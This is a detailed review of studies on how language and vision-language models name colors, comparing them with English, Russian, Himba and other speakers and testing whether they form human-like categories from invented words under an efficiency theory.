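Imel and Zaslavsky used the same 330 chips with two newer models, Google's multimodal Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's text-only Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters). Both models received the chips as RGB coordinates, one at a time and in random order. Gemini also named them from images. The models had to choose from the English words that Lindsey and Brown's participants had used when naming the chips freely.

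The researchers also calculated an "English-alignment" score, which measures how closely a model's naming system resembles that of English speakers. Gemini scored 0.69 with images and 0.65 with coordinates, and Llama scored 0.55. These scores are not on the same scale as the adjusted Rand index, so Gemini's 0.65 doesn't mean it did better than GPT-4, which scored 0.59 on that index. There is also no human ceiling for comparison, so it is hard to say how good 0.69 is.

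Comparisons within the study are safer. Showing Gemini the colors improved its score by only 0.04, so most of its agreement with English speakers doesn't depend on an image. The gap between Gemini and Llama is larger, and Llama's color categories are also coarser than English speakers'. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that this is because Llama is the smaller model. But Gemini was also trained on images, and two models are too few to separate the effects of size and image training.

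### Typical colors and the full set

*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* shows most directly how agreement depends on which colors are tested. The researchers showed images of the 330 chips to six open vision-language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked for one common word per chip and ruled out compounds such as "blue-green" and modifiers such as "light".

For 111 of the chips, the researchers could compare the answers with names people gave in a 1995 study by Julia Sturges and Allan Whitfield. These chips are strongly colored, typical examples whose names people tend to agree on. For the full set, they compared the answers with those of two computational naming models, NICE and Benavente, which calculate a name from a color's coordinates. The table gives the share of matching names.

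| Model | 111 typical chips, people | All chips, NICE | All chips, Benavente |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4.1V | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Molmo | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| JanusPro | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| InternVL2.5 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The paper's text gives a range of 94–98% for the typical chips, but only three of the six models fall within it. All six do worse on the full set. Because that set includes the typical chips, the drop on the less typical ones must be steeper than the table shows. GLM4.1V named every typical chip as people do. If NICE also gets those chips right, GLM4.1V's overall score of 0.78 implies a score of about two thirds on the rest.

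The reference changed along with the chips. A computational naming model only approximates what people say, so a vision-language model can lose points for giving the name that most people would give. The two computational models produce scores within 0.04 of each other, so the drop is not a quirk of one formula. But they could share some of their errors, and we would need human names for all 330 chips to know how much of the drop is real.

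### Naming without a list

The same researchers also let the models name colors freely. They used 957 colors originally from an online survey by the webcomic xkcd and collected 100 answers per color from each model. Every model used the same 21 core terms, which made up 68% of all answers. These were the eleven basic terms of English plus peach, magenta, lavender, teal, turquoise, olive, maroon, tan, coral and beige.

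The paper contrasts these 21 terms with the eleven basic categories found in people, but Berlin and Kay's eleven had to pass a strict test for being basic, while the 21 only had to appear in every model's answers. People also use well over eleven words when they name colors freely. In Toganas and colleagues' Almaty experiment, plain basic terms made up only 36% of the answers.

The models differed in how often they used names outside the 21 core terms. GLM4.1V and MiniCPM kept to those terms in more than 88% of their answers, so they called a wide range of blues "blue". Qwen2.5 and JanusPro used other names about half the time, mostly a basic term with a modifier, such as "light blue" or "dark red", and less often a separate word such as "crimson". People in Almaty used modifiers in 32% of their answers, but they also named about a quarter of the colors after foods, plants and other natural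 things, such as pistachio, swamp and brick. The comparison is loose because the people saw far fewer colors than the models and answered mostly in Russian.

In all six models, "green" covered the widest range of hues, while "yellow" and "orange" covered narrow ones. This resembles the results from Almaty, where people called 66% of the green samples green but only 39% of the yellow samples yellow. However, the researchers measured the models' hue ranges in HSV degrees. Greens that look fairly similar take up a large part of the HSV hue circle, so the range for green is wider in degrees than it looks to the eye.

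They also calculated how much information hue, saturation and value each gave about the name a model chose. Hue accounted for 58–74% of the total for the shared terms. This is plausible, but the calculation favored hue because it divided hue into 20 steps and the other two into ten each.

### The same color on a sofa

A plain patch is an unusual thing to name, so the researchers repeated the test with computer-rendered objects, including cubes, spheres, mugs, sofas and teddy bears, in all 957 colors. InternVL3 used modifiers in about 54% of its answers for sofas but 6.4% for cubes. Qwen2.5 used the 21 shared terms for 55% of plain patches and 90% of objects. A map made from plain patches may therefore be a poor guide to the color names a model gives in ordinary photographs.

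People's color judgments also depend on the object, since they remember familiar things in their typical colors. This memory effect doesn't obviously explain these results, because sofas and cubes have no typical color. Shading might matter, since a rendered object has lighter and darker areas that a flat patch lacks. Most of the reported changes are in how detailed the names are, and they don't show that a boundary such as the one between green and blue has moved.

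Another experiment varied the language model inside InternVL, a vision-language model. InternVL's vision encoder turns the image into vectors, and its language model writes the answer. The researchers kept the encoder and the training method the same and swapped in language models with 1, 2, 8 and 14 billion parameters. InternVL used one of the 21 shared terms in 73% of its answers with the smallest language model, 60% with the 8-billion-parameter one and 79% with the largest. "Brown" made up 10% of the answers with the smallest language model and only 3% with the 8-billion-parameter one.

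All versions of InternVL received the same visual information, so their differences must have arisen after the encoder. This is a little like how Himba and English speakers see much the same similarities between colors but put the boundaries between color names in different places. An unusual color name is therefore weak evidence that a model's vision is at fault. The results also show no steady trend with language model size, so a larger model won't necessarily name colors more like people do.

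### Tests published in 2026

The models in these naming tests all date from 2020 to 2025. No one appears to have published a comparable test of a leading 2026 model, although two 2026 studies look at related abilities.

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues asked judges to tell people's answers from machines' in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026). In the "color estimation" task, according to the preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, people and machines picked the dominant color of 785 photographs from the eleven basic color terms. Judges then saw a photograph with one answer and guessed whether it came from a person or a machine. They were right about 55% of the human answers and 61% of the machine answers; random guessing would give 50%. Most of the machine answers came from older image-analysis services by Google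 and Microsoft. The newest system tested on color was GPT-4o, from 2024, and judges could hardly tell its answers from people's in any of the study's six tasks.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants human-sounding answers, but it is weak evidence of where models draw color boundaries. Two people looking at a photograph of a brown dog on a lawn may answer "brown" and "green" even though they agree on the name of every patch, and a judge would accept either answer. Even a simple algorithm that reduces a picture to a few average colors passed as human 34% of the time.

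The other study, *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026), went from words to colors. The researchers tested 162 CLIP-type networks on 100 words for things such as foods, plants and abstract ideas. Each network ranked the 480 colors of a board game by how well they fit each word, and the researchers compared its top choices with those of 316 people. The networks' choices matched people's fairly well for foods and plants, but for abstract words the networks often chose blue regardless of what people had chosen. The words were not color names, so this test doesn't locate color-name boundaries either.

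### Centers and boundaries in people

People also agree more at the center of a color category than at its edges. Almost everyone gives a typical red the same name, but people give several names to a color between green and blue. The two groups of English speakers in the table above reached only 0.73 to 0.75 on the adjusted Rand index. In Almaty, people gave the expected name to 74% of the highly saturated samples but only 25% of the weakly saturated ones. The 25% figure exaggerates the disagreement, because calling a pale red "pink" counted as a mismatch. Even so, the 330 chips are probably a fairly easy test, since they leave out most muted colors.

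A model can score lower near boundaries and still do as well as a typical person, because people disagree there too. Suppose 55 out of 100 people call a chip blue and 45 call it green. A model that answers "green" gets this chip wrong, but so would 45 of the people. With enough chips like this, a model that matches the most common name 75% of the time could be doing as well as a typical person. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* doesn't report how often individual people match the most common name across the full set, so it can't show whether the six models are worse than people at boundaries. The Marjieh experiment is better evidence because it compared both GPT-4 and a second human group with the same British speakers, and GPT-4 matched those speakers less closely than the second group did.

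Even that comparison uses only the most frequent name for each chip, so the counts of 46 turquoise chips for GPT-4 and 15 for people don't show how serious the error is. The 31 extra chips could be borderline cases in which turquoise was a close second among people. GPT-4 would then need only a slight preference for the word to produce the difference, and the error would be minor. The extra chips could also include some that hardly anyone would call turquoise, which would be a serious error.

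Comparing all the answers for each chip, not just the most frequent one, would separate these cases. The comparison is difficult because people's answers vary when speakers draw the boundary in different places, while one model's answers to the same question vary because of random sampling, by an amount that depends on the model and its settings. In the free-naming test, GLM4.1V had 24 color names that it gave in all 100 attempts at naming at least one color, while Qwen2.5 had only two. A model could therefore put a boundary exactly where English speakers do on average, yet answer "green" every time for a chip that English speakers split on almost evenly between "green" and another name.

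## Do models follow the different color boundaries of other languages?

GPT-4 changes its color-name boundaries with the language of the prompt, at least in languages with plenty of written text. When prompted in Russian, it divides blue into dark and light categories, as Russian speakers do. Researchers have examined few other boundaries closely, and they know almost nothing about how models divide colors in languages with little written text.

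Other languages are a better test than English. A model that names colors well in English may have learned only which hex codes go with which English words. If its color boundaries change when the prompt is in Russian, the hex codes can't explain the change, because they are the same in both prompts. The model must have learned something about how Russian words divide up color.

A model could pass this test by picking an English name and translating it. Translating "blue" word for word can't produce two Russian blues, but translating "light blue" and "dark blue" might. A stricter test would use a boundary that cuts through an English category, such as the one between Himba *burou* and *serandu*, which runs through the middle of purple.

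### Russian blues in GPT-4

Russian has no single basic word for blue. *Siniy* covers the darker blues and *goluboy* the lighter ones. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh and colleagues translated their naming test into Russian and gave it to 51 native speakers and the GPT models. GPT-4 again supplied the list of 15 names they chose from. The table shows how many of the 330 chips had each name as their most frequent answer.

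| Name | Russian speakers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| *siniy* (dark blue) | 29 | 18 |
| *goluboy* (light blue) | 26 | 33 |
| *fioletovyy* (violet) | 32 | 27 |
| *lilovyy* (lilac) | 18 | 20 |

GPT-4 has both blue categories, and together they cover 51 chips on the map, close to the 55 they cover for people. People divide the blues almost evenly, but GPT-4 calls nearly two thirds of them *goluboy*. It probably switches to *siniy* at too dark a shade, though the counts don't show which chips account for the difference. GPT-3.5 makes a similar distinction, so a model can learn it from text alone.

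The purples are weaker evidence. *Lilovyy* was not among the words that the Russian participants most often listed as basic colors, and they could choose it only because GPT-4 had put it on the list. In *Studying the Effect of Globalization on Color Perception* (Niedermann, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), Russian speakers named the same chips in their own words. The most frequent name was *lilovyy* for just one chip, *sireneviy*, another word for lilac, for seven, and *siniy* and *goluboy* for 30 each. The list therefore seems to have created much of the lilac category, but the two blues appear with or without it.

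On the adjusted Rand index, GPT-4's Russian map scored 0.54 against Russian speakers, compared with 0.50 for GPT-3.5 and 0.35 for GPT-3. There was no second group of Russian speakers to show how high a human score would be. The score is also weak evidence that GPT-4 follows Russian in particular, because English speakers' map scored 0.55 against Russian speakers' map in the free-naming data that Niedermann and colleagues collected. The two studies used different procedures, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a model that used English boundaries might have done about as well as GPT-4. The way a model divides blue is better evidence of whether it follows Russian than the overall score is.

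### Two readings

Marjieh and colleagues suggest two interpretations of their result, and the naming data fit both. Language may change how the model represents the colors themselves, so that a dark blue and a light blue are further apart in Russian than in English. Or the model may represent the colors identically in both languages and attach different words to them.

Similarity ratings could help show whether Russian prompts change how a model represents colors or only which words it uses. Suppose a model rates the similarity of two neighboring blues on opposite sides of the Russian boundary, and of two equally spaced blues on the same side. If language changes the representation, the first pair should get a lower rating when the question is in Russian. If only the words differ, the ratings should stay the same. Marjieh and colleagues used Russian prompts only for naming, so they could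 not make this comparison.

Even if the ratings change, the model might be naming both colors first and then lowering its rating because the names differ. A more direct test would measure the model's activations for the same hex codes after a Russian and an English prompt. If the distances between colors differed between the prompts only in the last layers, where the model selects a word, that would favor the naming explanation. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) looks inside the models in this more direct way.

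A simulation shows that labels can in principle change how a network represents colors. In *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network*, Tomasello, Shaman and colleagues (2026) built a network of simulated neurons arranged like 12 areas of the human brain. The network first learned two shades of blue, which activated partly overlapping groups of neurons. The researchers then trained one copy with a separate label for each shade, as in Russian, and another with one label for both, as in English. The two blues produced distinct activity in the "Russian" copy and similar activity in the "English" one. But a shared label was likely to make the activity more similar, because the network strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. Language models learn differently, so the simulation doesn't show that labels affect them in the same way.

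### Russian blues in people

To support the first reading, Marjieh and colleagues cite an experiment on people from *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues, 2007). Participants saw three blue squares and chose which of the bottom two matched the one on top. All three stayed on the screen until the participant answered, so the task required little memory. When the bottom squares were close in color, Russian speakers were 124 milliseconds faster if one was *siniy* and the other *goluboy* than if both had the same name. English speakers showed no such advantage.

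The advantage disappeared when Russian speakers silently rehearsed a string of digits, but not when they held a spatial pattern in mind. This suggests they were using their words for blue during the task, and is weaker evidence that Russian had permanently changed how they see blue. The Russian speakers made more errors on the faster trials (13% compared with 7%), but the researchers concluded that a trade-off between speed and accuracy did not explain the results.

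*Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination* (Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes, 2020) proposed a different explanation. Dark blues are harder to tell apart on a light background, and pairs of dark blues counted as same-name pairs. The Russian speakers were slower overall, which could have exaggerated this difficulty and made the pairs that crossed the boundary look fast by comparison. The original experiment also had only four trials for each pair of colors.

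With 40 trials per pair, Martinovic and colleagues found no advantage at the boundary between the two blues. Their monitor could show only 15 of the original 20 blues, and nearly all the Russian speakers had grown up bilingual in the Baltic states. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in Moscow with people who spoke only Russian or had learned English later. These participants were faster at the boundary between *goluboy* and green, but again showed no advantage at the boundary between *goluboy* and *siniy*.

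Russian speakers did switch names more sharply than the comparison group, who sorted the same colors into "dark blue" and "light blue". The second interpretation predicts this combination of a difference in naming and no difference in speed.

The wider evidence is mixed. Tomasello and colleagues cite studies that found language-specific effects in Korean speakers and in Lithuanian-Norwegian bilinguals, and others that found more limited effects or none. According to *Language and Color Perception*, Korean speakers show category effects that English speakers lack, though both groups can detect equally small color differences. The 2026 failure to replicate the Greek brain-response experiment also counts against an early effect on vision. The human evidence therefore gives little reason to prefer the first reading for models.

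In the 2007 experiment, English speakers who sorted the 20 blues into "light blue" and "dark blue" put the boundary almost exactly where Russian speakers put theirs (8.6 and 8.7 on the 20-step scale). A model could therefore divide the blues correctly by internally translating "light blue" as *goluboy*, without having learned a separate Russian boundary.

### Twenty-two languages

Niedermann and colleagues ran a much broader test in 22 languages, including Arabic and Vietnamese. They recruited 2,280 people online who had each grown up speaking only one language. Each person named 50 of the 330 chips, using a single everyday word for each. GPT-4 received the same instructions in each language, with hex codes in place of visible colors, and named each chip 50 times. GPT-4V, which accepts images, saw the colors and named each chip once.

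The researchers used GPT-4 as an extreme case of globalization because it had learned from text in many languages. Its color maps differed between languages, though it might have used one map for all of them. They also differed from people's maps. In almost every language, GPT-4 used more color terms than people did, and it used rarer ones, such as "bronze", "mint" and "burgundy" in English. On average, people's color words overlapped with GPT-4's by 59%.

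GPT-4's maps tended to have more terms for languages whose speakers used more, but the correlation was only 0.39, which falls just short of statistical significance by the usual test for the study's 25 groups of speakers. The number of terms also doesn't show where the boundaries are. The researchers did not report how closely GPT-4's map for each language matched its speakers' map, or how similar GPT-4's maps were to one another, so the study can't show how far GPT-4 blurs the differences between languages.

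In the published maps, Vietnamese *xanh*, which covers both green and blue, was the most frequent name for at least 140 chips in both the human map and GPT-4's. GPT-4 therefore did not apply the English boundary between green and blue. This was an easy case, though, because the instructions ruled out compound words, which Vietnamese speakers often use to specify which kind of *xanh* they mean.

In German, GPT-4's most common name was *türkis* (turquoise), which it gave to 55 chips. German speakers did not prefer that name for any chip. In Arabic, GPT-4 chose turquoise for 27 chips and green for 36, while Arabic speakers chose turquoise for none and green for 84. GPT-4 also uses turquoise more than English speakers do, so it is not applying their boundaries to German and Arabic. It seems to carry its own overuse of the word from one language to another.

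Some of the human maps are also unreliable. The average Rand index between two halves of a language's speakers was 0.69, but it was only 0.43 for Japanese and 0.42 for Korean. The Japanese map has separate regions for *midori* and *midori-iro*, which both mean green, so a model could score lower for consistently using one word.

### Names shared by several models

*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* counted the color names that all the tested models used in each language. By this measure, the models did best in Chinese, with 22 shared names, and English, with 21. They shared 13 in Spanish, nine in German, eight in Russian, seven each in Italian and Portuguese, and six each in French, Japanese and Korean. The paper attributes these differences to unequal training data, which fits with two observations: related languages had different counts, and most of the models come from Chinese developers.

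However, these counts are a poor measure of the models' color vocabulary. The shared Italian names include *azzurro* (a lighter blue) and *verde acqua* (aqua green) but not *verde* (green) or *rosso* (red), even though green was the models' most frequent color in Italian. One model's odd answers are enough to remove an ordinary word from the list. The researchers also did not compare the answers with those of speakers of each language, so the counts don't show whether the models apply English color boundaries to other languages.

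### Translating color names

Mylonas, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Colour in Translation*, tested translation directly. They collected 70,052 usable answers from speakers of American English, British English, French, Greek and Himba, who named 600 colors. For each group, they trained a statistical model to predict how often people would use each name for any color. On colors left out of training, the models predicted the most frequent name 95% of the time in Himba, but only 65% of the time in American English, where speakers choose among many more names.

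The researchers also used these models to estimate how many names each group needs to cover the whole color range. They estimated 47 for American English, 32 each for British English and Greek, 27 for French and seven for Himba. The large gap between American and British English is a reason for caution. The estimate for American English ranged from 32 to 47 depending on the type of statistical model.

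Mylonas and colleagues used these names as a benchmark for Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic. They asked it to translate color words and then give the best RGB example of each translation. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many letter sequences and words it shared with a reference translation. They scored each color by its distance from the sample that speakers most often gave that name, using a newer color space than CIELAB in which a distance above 10 is a very large difference.

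| Language translated into | Word score (higher is better) | Color error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| American English | 73.2 | 16.9 |
| British English | 67.2 | 19.3 |
| French | 54.6 | 16.9 |
| Greek | 54.3 | 18.6 |
| Himba | 28.9 | 28.1 |

The word scores understate Claude's ability because they penalize synonyms. For example, "lavender" scored 7 when the reference was "lilac". The color errors are stronger evidence of a weakness, because Claude gave mostly the same RGB values for corresponding words in different languages. It gave (0, 0, 255) for English "blue", French *bleu* and Greek *ble*, although *ble* means dark blue and Greek has another word, *galazio*, for light blue. Mylonas and colleagues conclude that Claude applies one set of "universal" colors to every language.

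It is less clear that these colors come from English speakers. If they did, Claude's error should be much smaller in English than in other languages, but its error in American English is the same as in French. Claude may have been giving standard screen colors, such as the (0, 0, 255) that defines "blue" on web pages, instead of the colors people consider typical. The errors also depend on which reference colors are used, since those in an earlier statistical model of English color names differed from the new American English ones by 10.6 on average. A best example doesn't show where a category ends, so Claude could give the same example in two languages and still draw different boundaries.

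### Languages with few color words or little text

Himba has few color terms and almost no written text. When Mylonas and colleagues gave Claude Himba color words to translate, it consistently failed, so they dropped Himba as a source language. But when it translated into Himba from other languages, it readily supplied RGB values for the words it had produced. Its word scores for Himba ranged from 49 when translating from British English to 4 when translating from Greek. The researchers ran each language pair in its own chat session, so one bad session could have affected all the answers for that pair.

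Across the five groups, word scores rose with the number of Wikipedia articles in the group's language, which ranged from none for Himba to 7.1 million for English. Five groups are too few to establish a general pattern, especially when two of them share the same Wikipedia. But Vietnamese speakers use relatively few color terms, and GPT-4 also used relatively few in Vietnamese, which suggests that a small color vocabulary is not the main obstacle. Lack of text is the more likely problem, although one language with little text is not enough evidence to confirm this.

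No one appears to have mapped how a model names colors in Himba or in any of the 110 unwritten languages in the World Color Survey. Such a map could show whether a model follows a language's own color boundaries or translates English color names. Himba splits the colors English calls "purple" between *burou* and *serandu*, so a model that translated "purple" into Himba would use the same name on both sides of that boundary.

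## Do models make up human-like color categories when the words are new?

Some language models do. When Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash learns invented color words with random meanings and passes them on through a chain of prompts, the words end up dividing colors much as human languages do. Other large models arrive at simpler systems, and small ones usually end up with a single word for all colors. It is unclear whether the successful models create these categories or reuse ones they learned from text.

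A model that names colors well in English or Russian could be repeating what people have written about "green" or *goluboy*. Invented words such as *feglu* make a useful test because no one has used them to write about color. But an invented language has no speakers to compare the model with, so researchers judge the model's color categories against a theory of efficiency and the color maps of existing languages.

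### What makes color words efficient

In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) argue that a vocabulary has to balance simplicity against accuracy. Using a single word for all colors is as simple as possible but gives a listener no information about which color is meant, while having a separate word for every shade is the most informative and the most complex.

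Their theory, the information bottleneck, measures both sides in bits. A speaker sees a color U, but not with perfect precision, so what she has in mind is a percept M, which spreads some probability over similar colors. She then chooses a word W. Complexity is I(M;W), the amount of information the word carries about her percept:

I(M;W) = Σ p(m) q(w|m) log₂ [q(w|m) / q(w)]

Here p(m) is how often speakers need to express percept m, q(w|m) is the chance that they use word w for it, and q(w) is how often they use that word overall. Accuracy is I(W;U), the amount of information the word carries about the color itself.

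Suppose there are only four colors, two greens and two blues, all equally common. Each percept points to its own color with probability 0.8 and to its neighbor, the other green or the other blue, with probability 0.2.

| Vocabulary | Complexity | Accuracy | Efficiency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| one word for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one word for the greens, one for the blues | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| two words, each for one green and one blue | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
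| four words | 2 | 1.28 | 0 |

Before hearing a word, the listener has four equally likely colors to choose from, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. A word for the greens leaves two equally likely colors, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so it conveys 1 bit. A word for one green and one blue leaves all four colors possible, two at 40% and two at 10%. That is 1.72 bits of uncertainty, so the word conveys only 0.28 bits. The two-word vocabularies are equally complex, but the one that groups neighboring colors conveys far more. Going from two words to four adds 1 bit of complexity but only 0.28 bits of accuracy, because the percepts blur neighboring colors together.

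The best vocabulary is the one with the lowest value of

F = I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

where β sets how much a bit of accuracy is worth. At β = 1.03, the vocabulary that separates greens from blues scores −0.03. One word scores 0, four words score 0.68 and the mixed-up pair scores 0.71. Four words don't beat two until β passes 3.6.

Efficiency loss is the gap between a vocabulary's F and the lowest possible F, divided by β, using the β that makes the result smallest. For the mixed-up pair it is 0.72, which equals the accuracy lost by not grouping neighbors. The other three vocabularies have no loss, though for the four-word vocabulary this holds only as β becomes very large. An efficient vocabulary can therefore be simple or detailed, and even a vocabulary with a single, useless word counts as efficient.

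### How close human languages come

Zaslavsky and colleagues applied this to the World Color Survey languages and English, modeling each percept as a bell curve in CIELAB with a standard deviation of 8 units. The languages had an average loss of 0.18 bits. The β that fit them best averaged 1.03, so accuracy mattered only slightly more than simplicity. The researchers also made 39 altered versions of each language by shifting its naming map along the hue axis. For 93% of the languages, the real version was more efficient than all 39 altered ones.

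The theory also accounts for some of the disagreement among speakers. As β rises, the optimal vocabulary gains categories in roughly the order Berlin and Kay described, and each new category starts weak, with no clear majority for its name. For example, Agarabi and Dyimini have similar color systems with six main categories, but Dyimini speakers agree on blue much more than Agarabi speakers do. The theory places the two languages close together on the same path, with Dyimini slightly further along.

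The theory fails most clearly on yellow. It predicts that yellow emerges first, followed by black, white and red, but the surveyed languages with the fewest terms have black, white and red without a separate yellow. The early appearance of yellow in the theory is consistent with its prominence among the chips in CIELAB. The researchers suggest that the mismatch may arise because the simplest languages are reasonably efficient but not optimal.

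The theory also depends on an estimate of how often people need to talk about each color, which Zaslavsky and colleagues derived from the naming data. To avoid circularity, they tested the estimate on languages they had left out. When they instead assumed that all colors come up equally often, the average loss rose only from 0.18 to 0.24. But the theory's optimal maps looked much less like the real ones, with the average difference rising from 0.31 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The estimate therefore matters less to the finding that languages are efficient than to the finding that efficiency predicts their maps.

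Efficiency also isn't enough to make a vocabulary human-like. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) generated 800 artificial vocabularies. For each one, they picked three to ten color chips at random as category centers and gave most nearby chips the same name as the center. These vocabularies tended to be more efficient than the human ones, but 38% of them were unlike any surveyed language. So a model could reach near-perfect efficiency with categories that no human community uses.

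### Passing invented words from person to person

Iterated learning is an experiment that works like the game of telephone. One person sees a few examples of an invented language and then labels everything, including items the examples didn't cover. A sample of these labels becomes the next person's examples. Because each learner fills gaps by guessing, the learners' own expectations gradually replace the original language. This has been proved mathematically for learners who share the same prior beliefs, update them by Bayes' rule, and pick a language at random in proportion to how probable they now think it is. With such learners, the chain eventually produces each language with the probability they gave it before seeing any examples.

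Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013), in *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, ran 30 such chains of 13 people each. Each chain used two to six invented words. Each person saw six labeled colors per word, and these stayed on the screen while the person labeled all 330 survey colors. Twenty of the chains started from a random assignment of words to colors.

The random systems quickly became orderly. From the fourth learner onward, they differed from the World Color Survey languages no more than those languages differ from one another. Grouping neighboring colors would produce some resemblance by itself, so the researchers also shifted the final systems along the hue dimension. The shifted versions matched the surveyed languages less well, which means the chains had produced boundaries in human-like places.

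All the participants spoke English, so they could have relied on English categories. To check, Xu and colleagues had nine other people name the colors with six English words. The nine resulting maps were much more similar to one another than to the systems from the chains. This is a weak test, because a three-word system will differ from a six-word map even if the learner formed it by merging "red" with "yellow" and "green" with "blue". The researchers say a proper control would need speakers of many languages, including languages of non-industrial societies.

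### Passing invented words from prompt to prompt

Imel and Zaslavsky repeated this experiment with language models. Their 2025 study used Gemini and Llama, the two models from their English naming test. A longer version, *Evolution and Compression in LLMs* (2026), adds Google's Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (32 billion).

Each prompt lists examples that pair three numbers with an invented word such as *tovo*, *narp* or *feglu*. The numbers are a chip's RGB values on a scale from 0 to 1, but the prompt calls them "features" and never mentions color. The model then labels all 330 chips one at a time, with its ten most recent answers kept in context. A random sample of its labels becomes the examples in the next prompt, and the process repeats for up to 13 rounds. Every round uses the same model, and only the examples carry over. For two to six words, the chains began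 with the random examples that Xu and colleagues had used. The researchers also ran a 14-word version to compare with English.

All four models' color systems became more efficient and more like those of the surveyed languages. They came close to the limit of efficiency after about four rounds, roughly as fast as people's did. Gemini's final systems covered nearly the same range of complexity as human languages, but Llama's, Gemma's and Qwen's stayed at the simple end of that range.

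The 14-word version required a model to use 84 examples at once. The researchers also tested whether the models could recall the labels in the prompt. All four reached about 80% accuracy with fewer words, but only Gemini sometimes did so in the 14-word version. Difficulty using a long prompt probably explains much of the difference at 14 words.

Four smaller models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, did much worse. Of their 20 chains, 19 ended with a single word for all the colors, and the other ended with two words. As in the four-color example, a one-word vocabulary has no efficiency loss, so a falling loss is weak evidence of human-like categories unless the complexity stays above zero.

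A model can also name colors efficiently in ordinary English without naming them as English speakers do. In the 2025 study, Llama's English map had the lowest efficiency loss of those tested but was the least like English speakers' map. The 2026 version, however, gives Llama as an example of a very large model whose size and training guaranteed neither efficiency nor agreement with English. The random vocabularies that Carlsson and colleagues generated are therefore firmer evidence that a system can be efficient without being human-like.

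Gemini stood out from the other models in two further checks. When Imel and Zaslavsky shifted the final systems along the hue dimension, Gemini's systems became clearly less efficient and less human-like, but the results for the other three models were less conclusive. Some of those models' improvement may therefore have come only from giving similar colors the same word. They also ran the 14-word chains with a simple program that gives each chip the same word as the example with the closest RGB values. Gemini matched human languages better than this program did, but the leading open models matched them less well.

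Gemini's chains surpassed the human chains in efficiency and in similarity to the surveyed languages, but this doesn't necessarily mean that Gemini is more biased toward human-like categories than people are. The same model produced every generation of a Gemini chain, while a human chain passed through 13 people, whose different habits and lapses of attention could have added noise.

### Did the models already know the categories?

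Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that a human-like bias toward efficient categories guided the models, and that they weren't merely imitating their training data. The invented words rule out the simplest kind of imitation, since a model can't have memorized what *tovo* means, but a model could still use color categories it already has. RGB is a common format, so a model could classify (0.74, 0.13, 0.20) as red and, if other reds are also labeled *tovo*, treat *tovo* as another word for "red".

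The comparison with the nearest-neighbor program doesn't settle this. It shows that Gemini was doing more than comparing RGB numbers, but a model that recognized the colors would also beat the program.

The mathematics of iterated learning doesn't distinguish a preference for efficient categories from knowledge of human categories either, because both could lead to the same final system. At best, a chain shows the biases its learners started with, and a language model's biases include whatever it learned about color from text. The human experiment has the same problem, since its participants already knew English color words.

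Another experiment by Imel and Zaslavsky suggests that familiarity with the input matters. They gave Gemini four invented words for 64 circles that differed in size and in the angle of a line inside. Gemini had difficulty with the task when the prompt described each circle with two numbers. When the prompt showed pictures instead, the words gradually came to cover more compact groups of circles. Their explanation is that people often write colors as numbers online, while probably no text connects pairs of numbers with the look of these circles. This is plausible, but it also implies that in the main experiment Gemini drew on what it had already learned about color.

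The pictures are still evidence of a more general tendency to form orderly categories, since human languages have no standard names for such circles that a model could copy. The evidence is preliminary because the researchers show only four of these chains and haven't yet tested whether the categories became more efficient.

Copying English categories also can't fully explain the color chains. A model with three words has to merge some of the English categories, and copying doesn't determine which ones. Gemini's mergers resembled those of real languages. It may have combined familiar colors that it represented as similar, such as red and orange. That would require information about how colors relate to each other, but no special bias toward efficiency.

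One way to test this would be to replace each RGB value with 1 minus that value before putting it in the prompt. Yellow (1, 1, 0) would then appear as blue (0, 0, 1), but the distances between all the colors would stay the same. A model that only compared numbers would group the chips as before, while one that recognized colors would draw its boundaries where the inverted colors change category, which would often be wrong for the real chips.

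Imel and Zaslavsky say the origin of the bias is unclear and suggest training data, instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) and model size as possible sources. They have some evidence from ordinary English color naming, which they tested on versions of Olmo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, saved at different points in training. The model's agreement with English speakers rose only a little during the first stage, on up to 6 trillion tokens (pieces of text), then jumped within 1,000 steps of the second stage, which included instruction data. A similar test with invented words could show whether the ability to form new categories appears at the same point.

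### Networks that start without any words

A simpler way to exclude knowledge of English is to use networks that have never seen text. Carlsson and colleagues trained pairs of very small neural networks, one as a speaker and one as a listener. The speaker receives a chip's CIELAB coordinates and produces a word, and the listener has to pick out the chip. Both then receive a reward of

exp(−0.001 d²)

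where d is the CIELAB distance between the speaker's chip and the listener's. A guess 10 units away earns 0.90 of the full reward, and one 30 units away earns 0.41. After the game, the speaker names a sample of 300 colors, and a new speaker learns from those names.

The researchers also tested learning and communication separately. Chains with learning but no game tended to produce systems simpler than human ones, and about 6% collapsed into a single word. A single pair of networks playing the game, with no later generations, often produced systems more complex than any in the World Color Survey. This single-pair setup repeated the experiment in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*. Combining learning and communication kept the systems within the human range, even when the networks had 100 words available.

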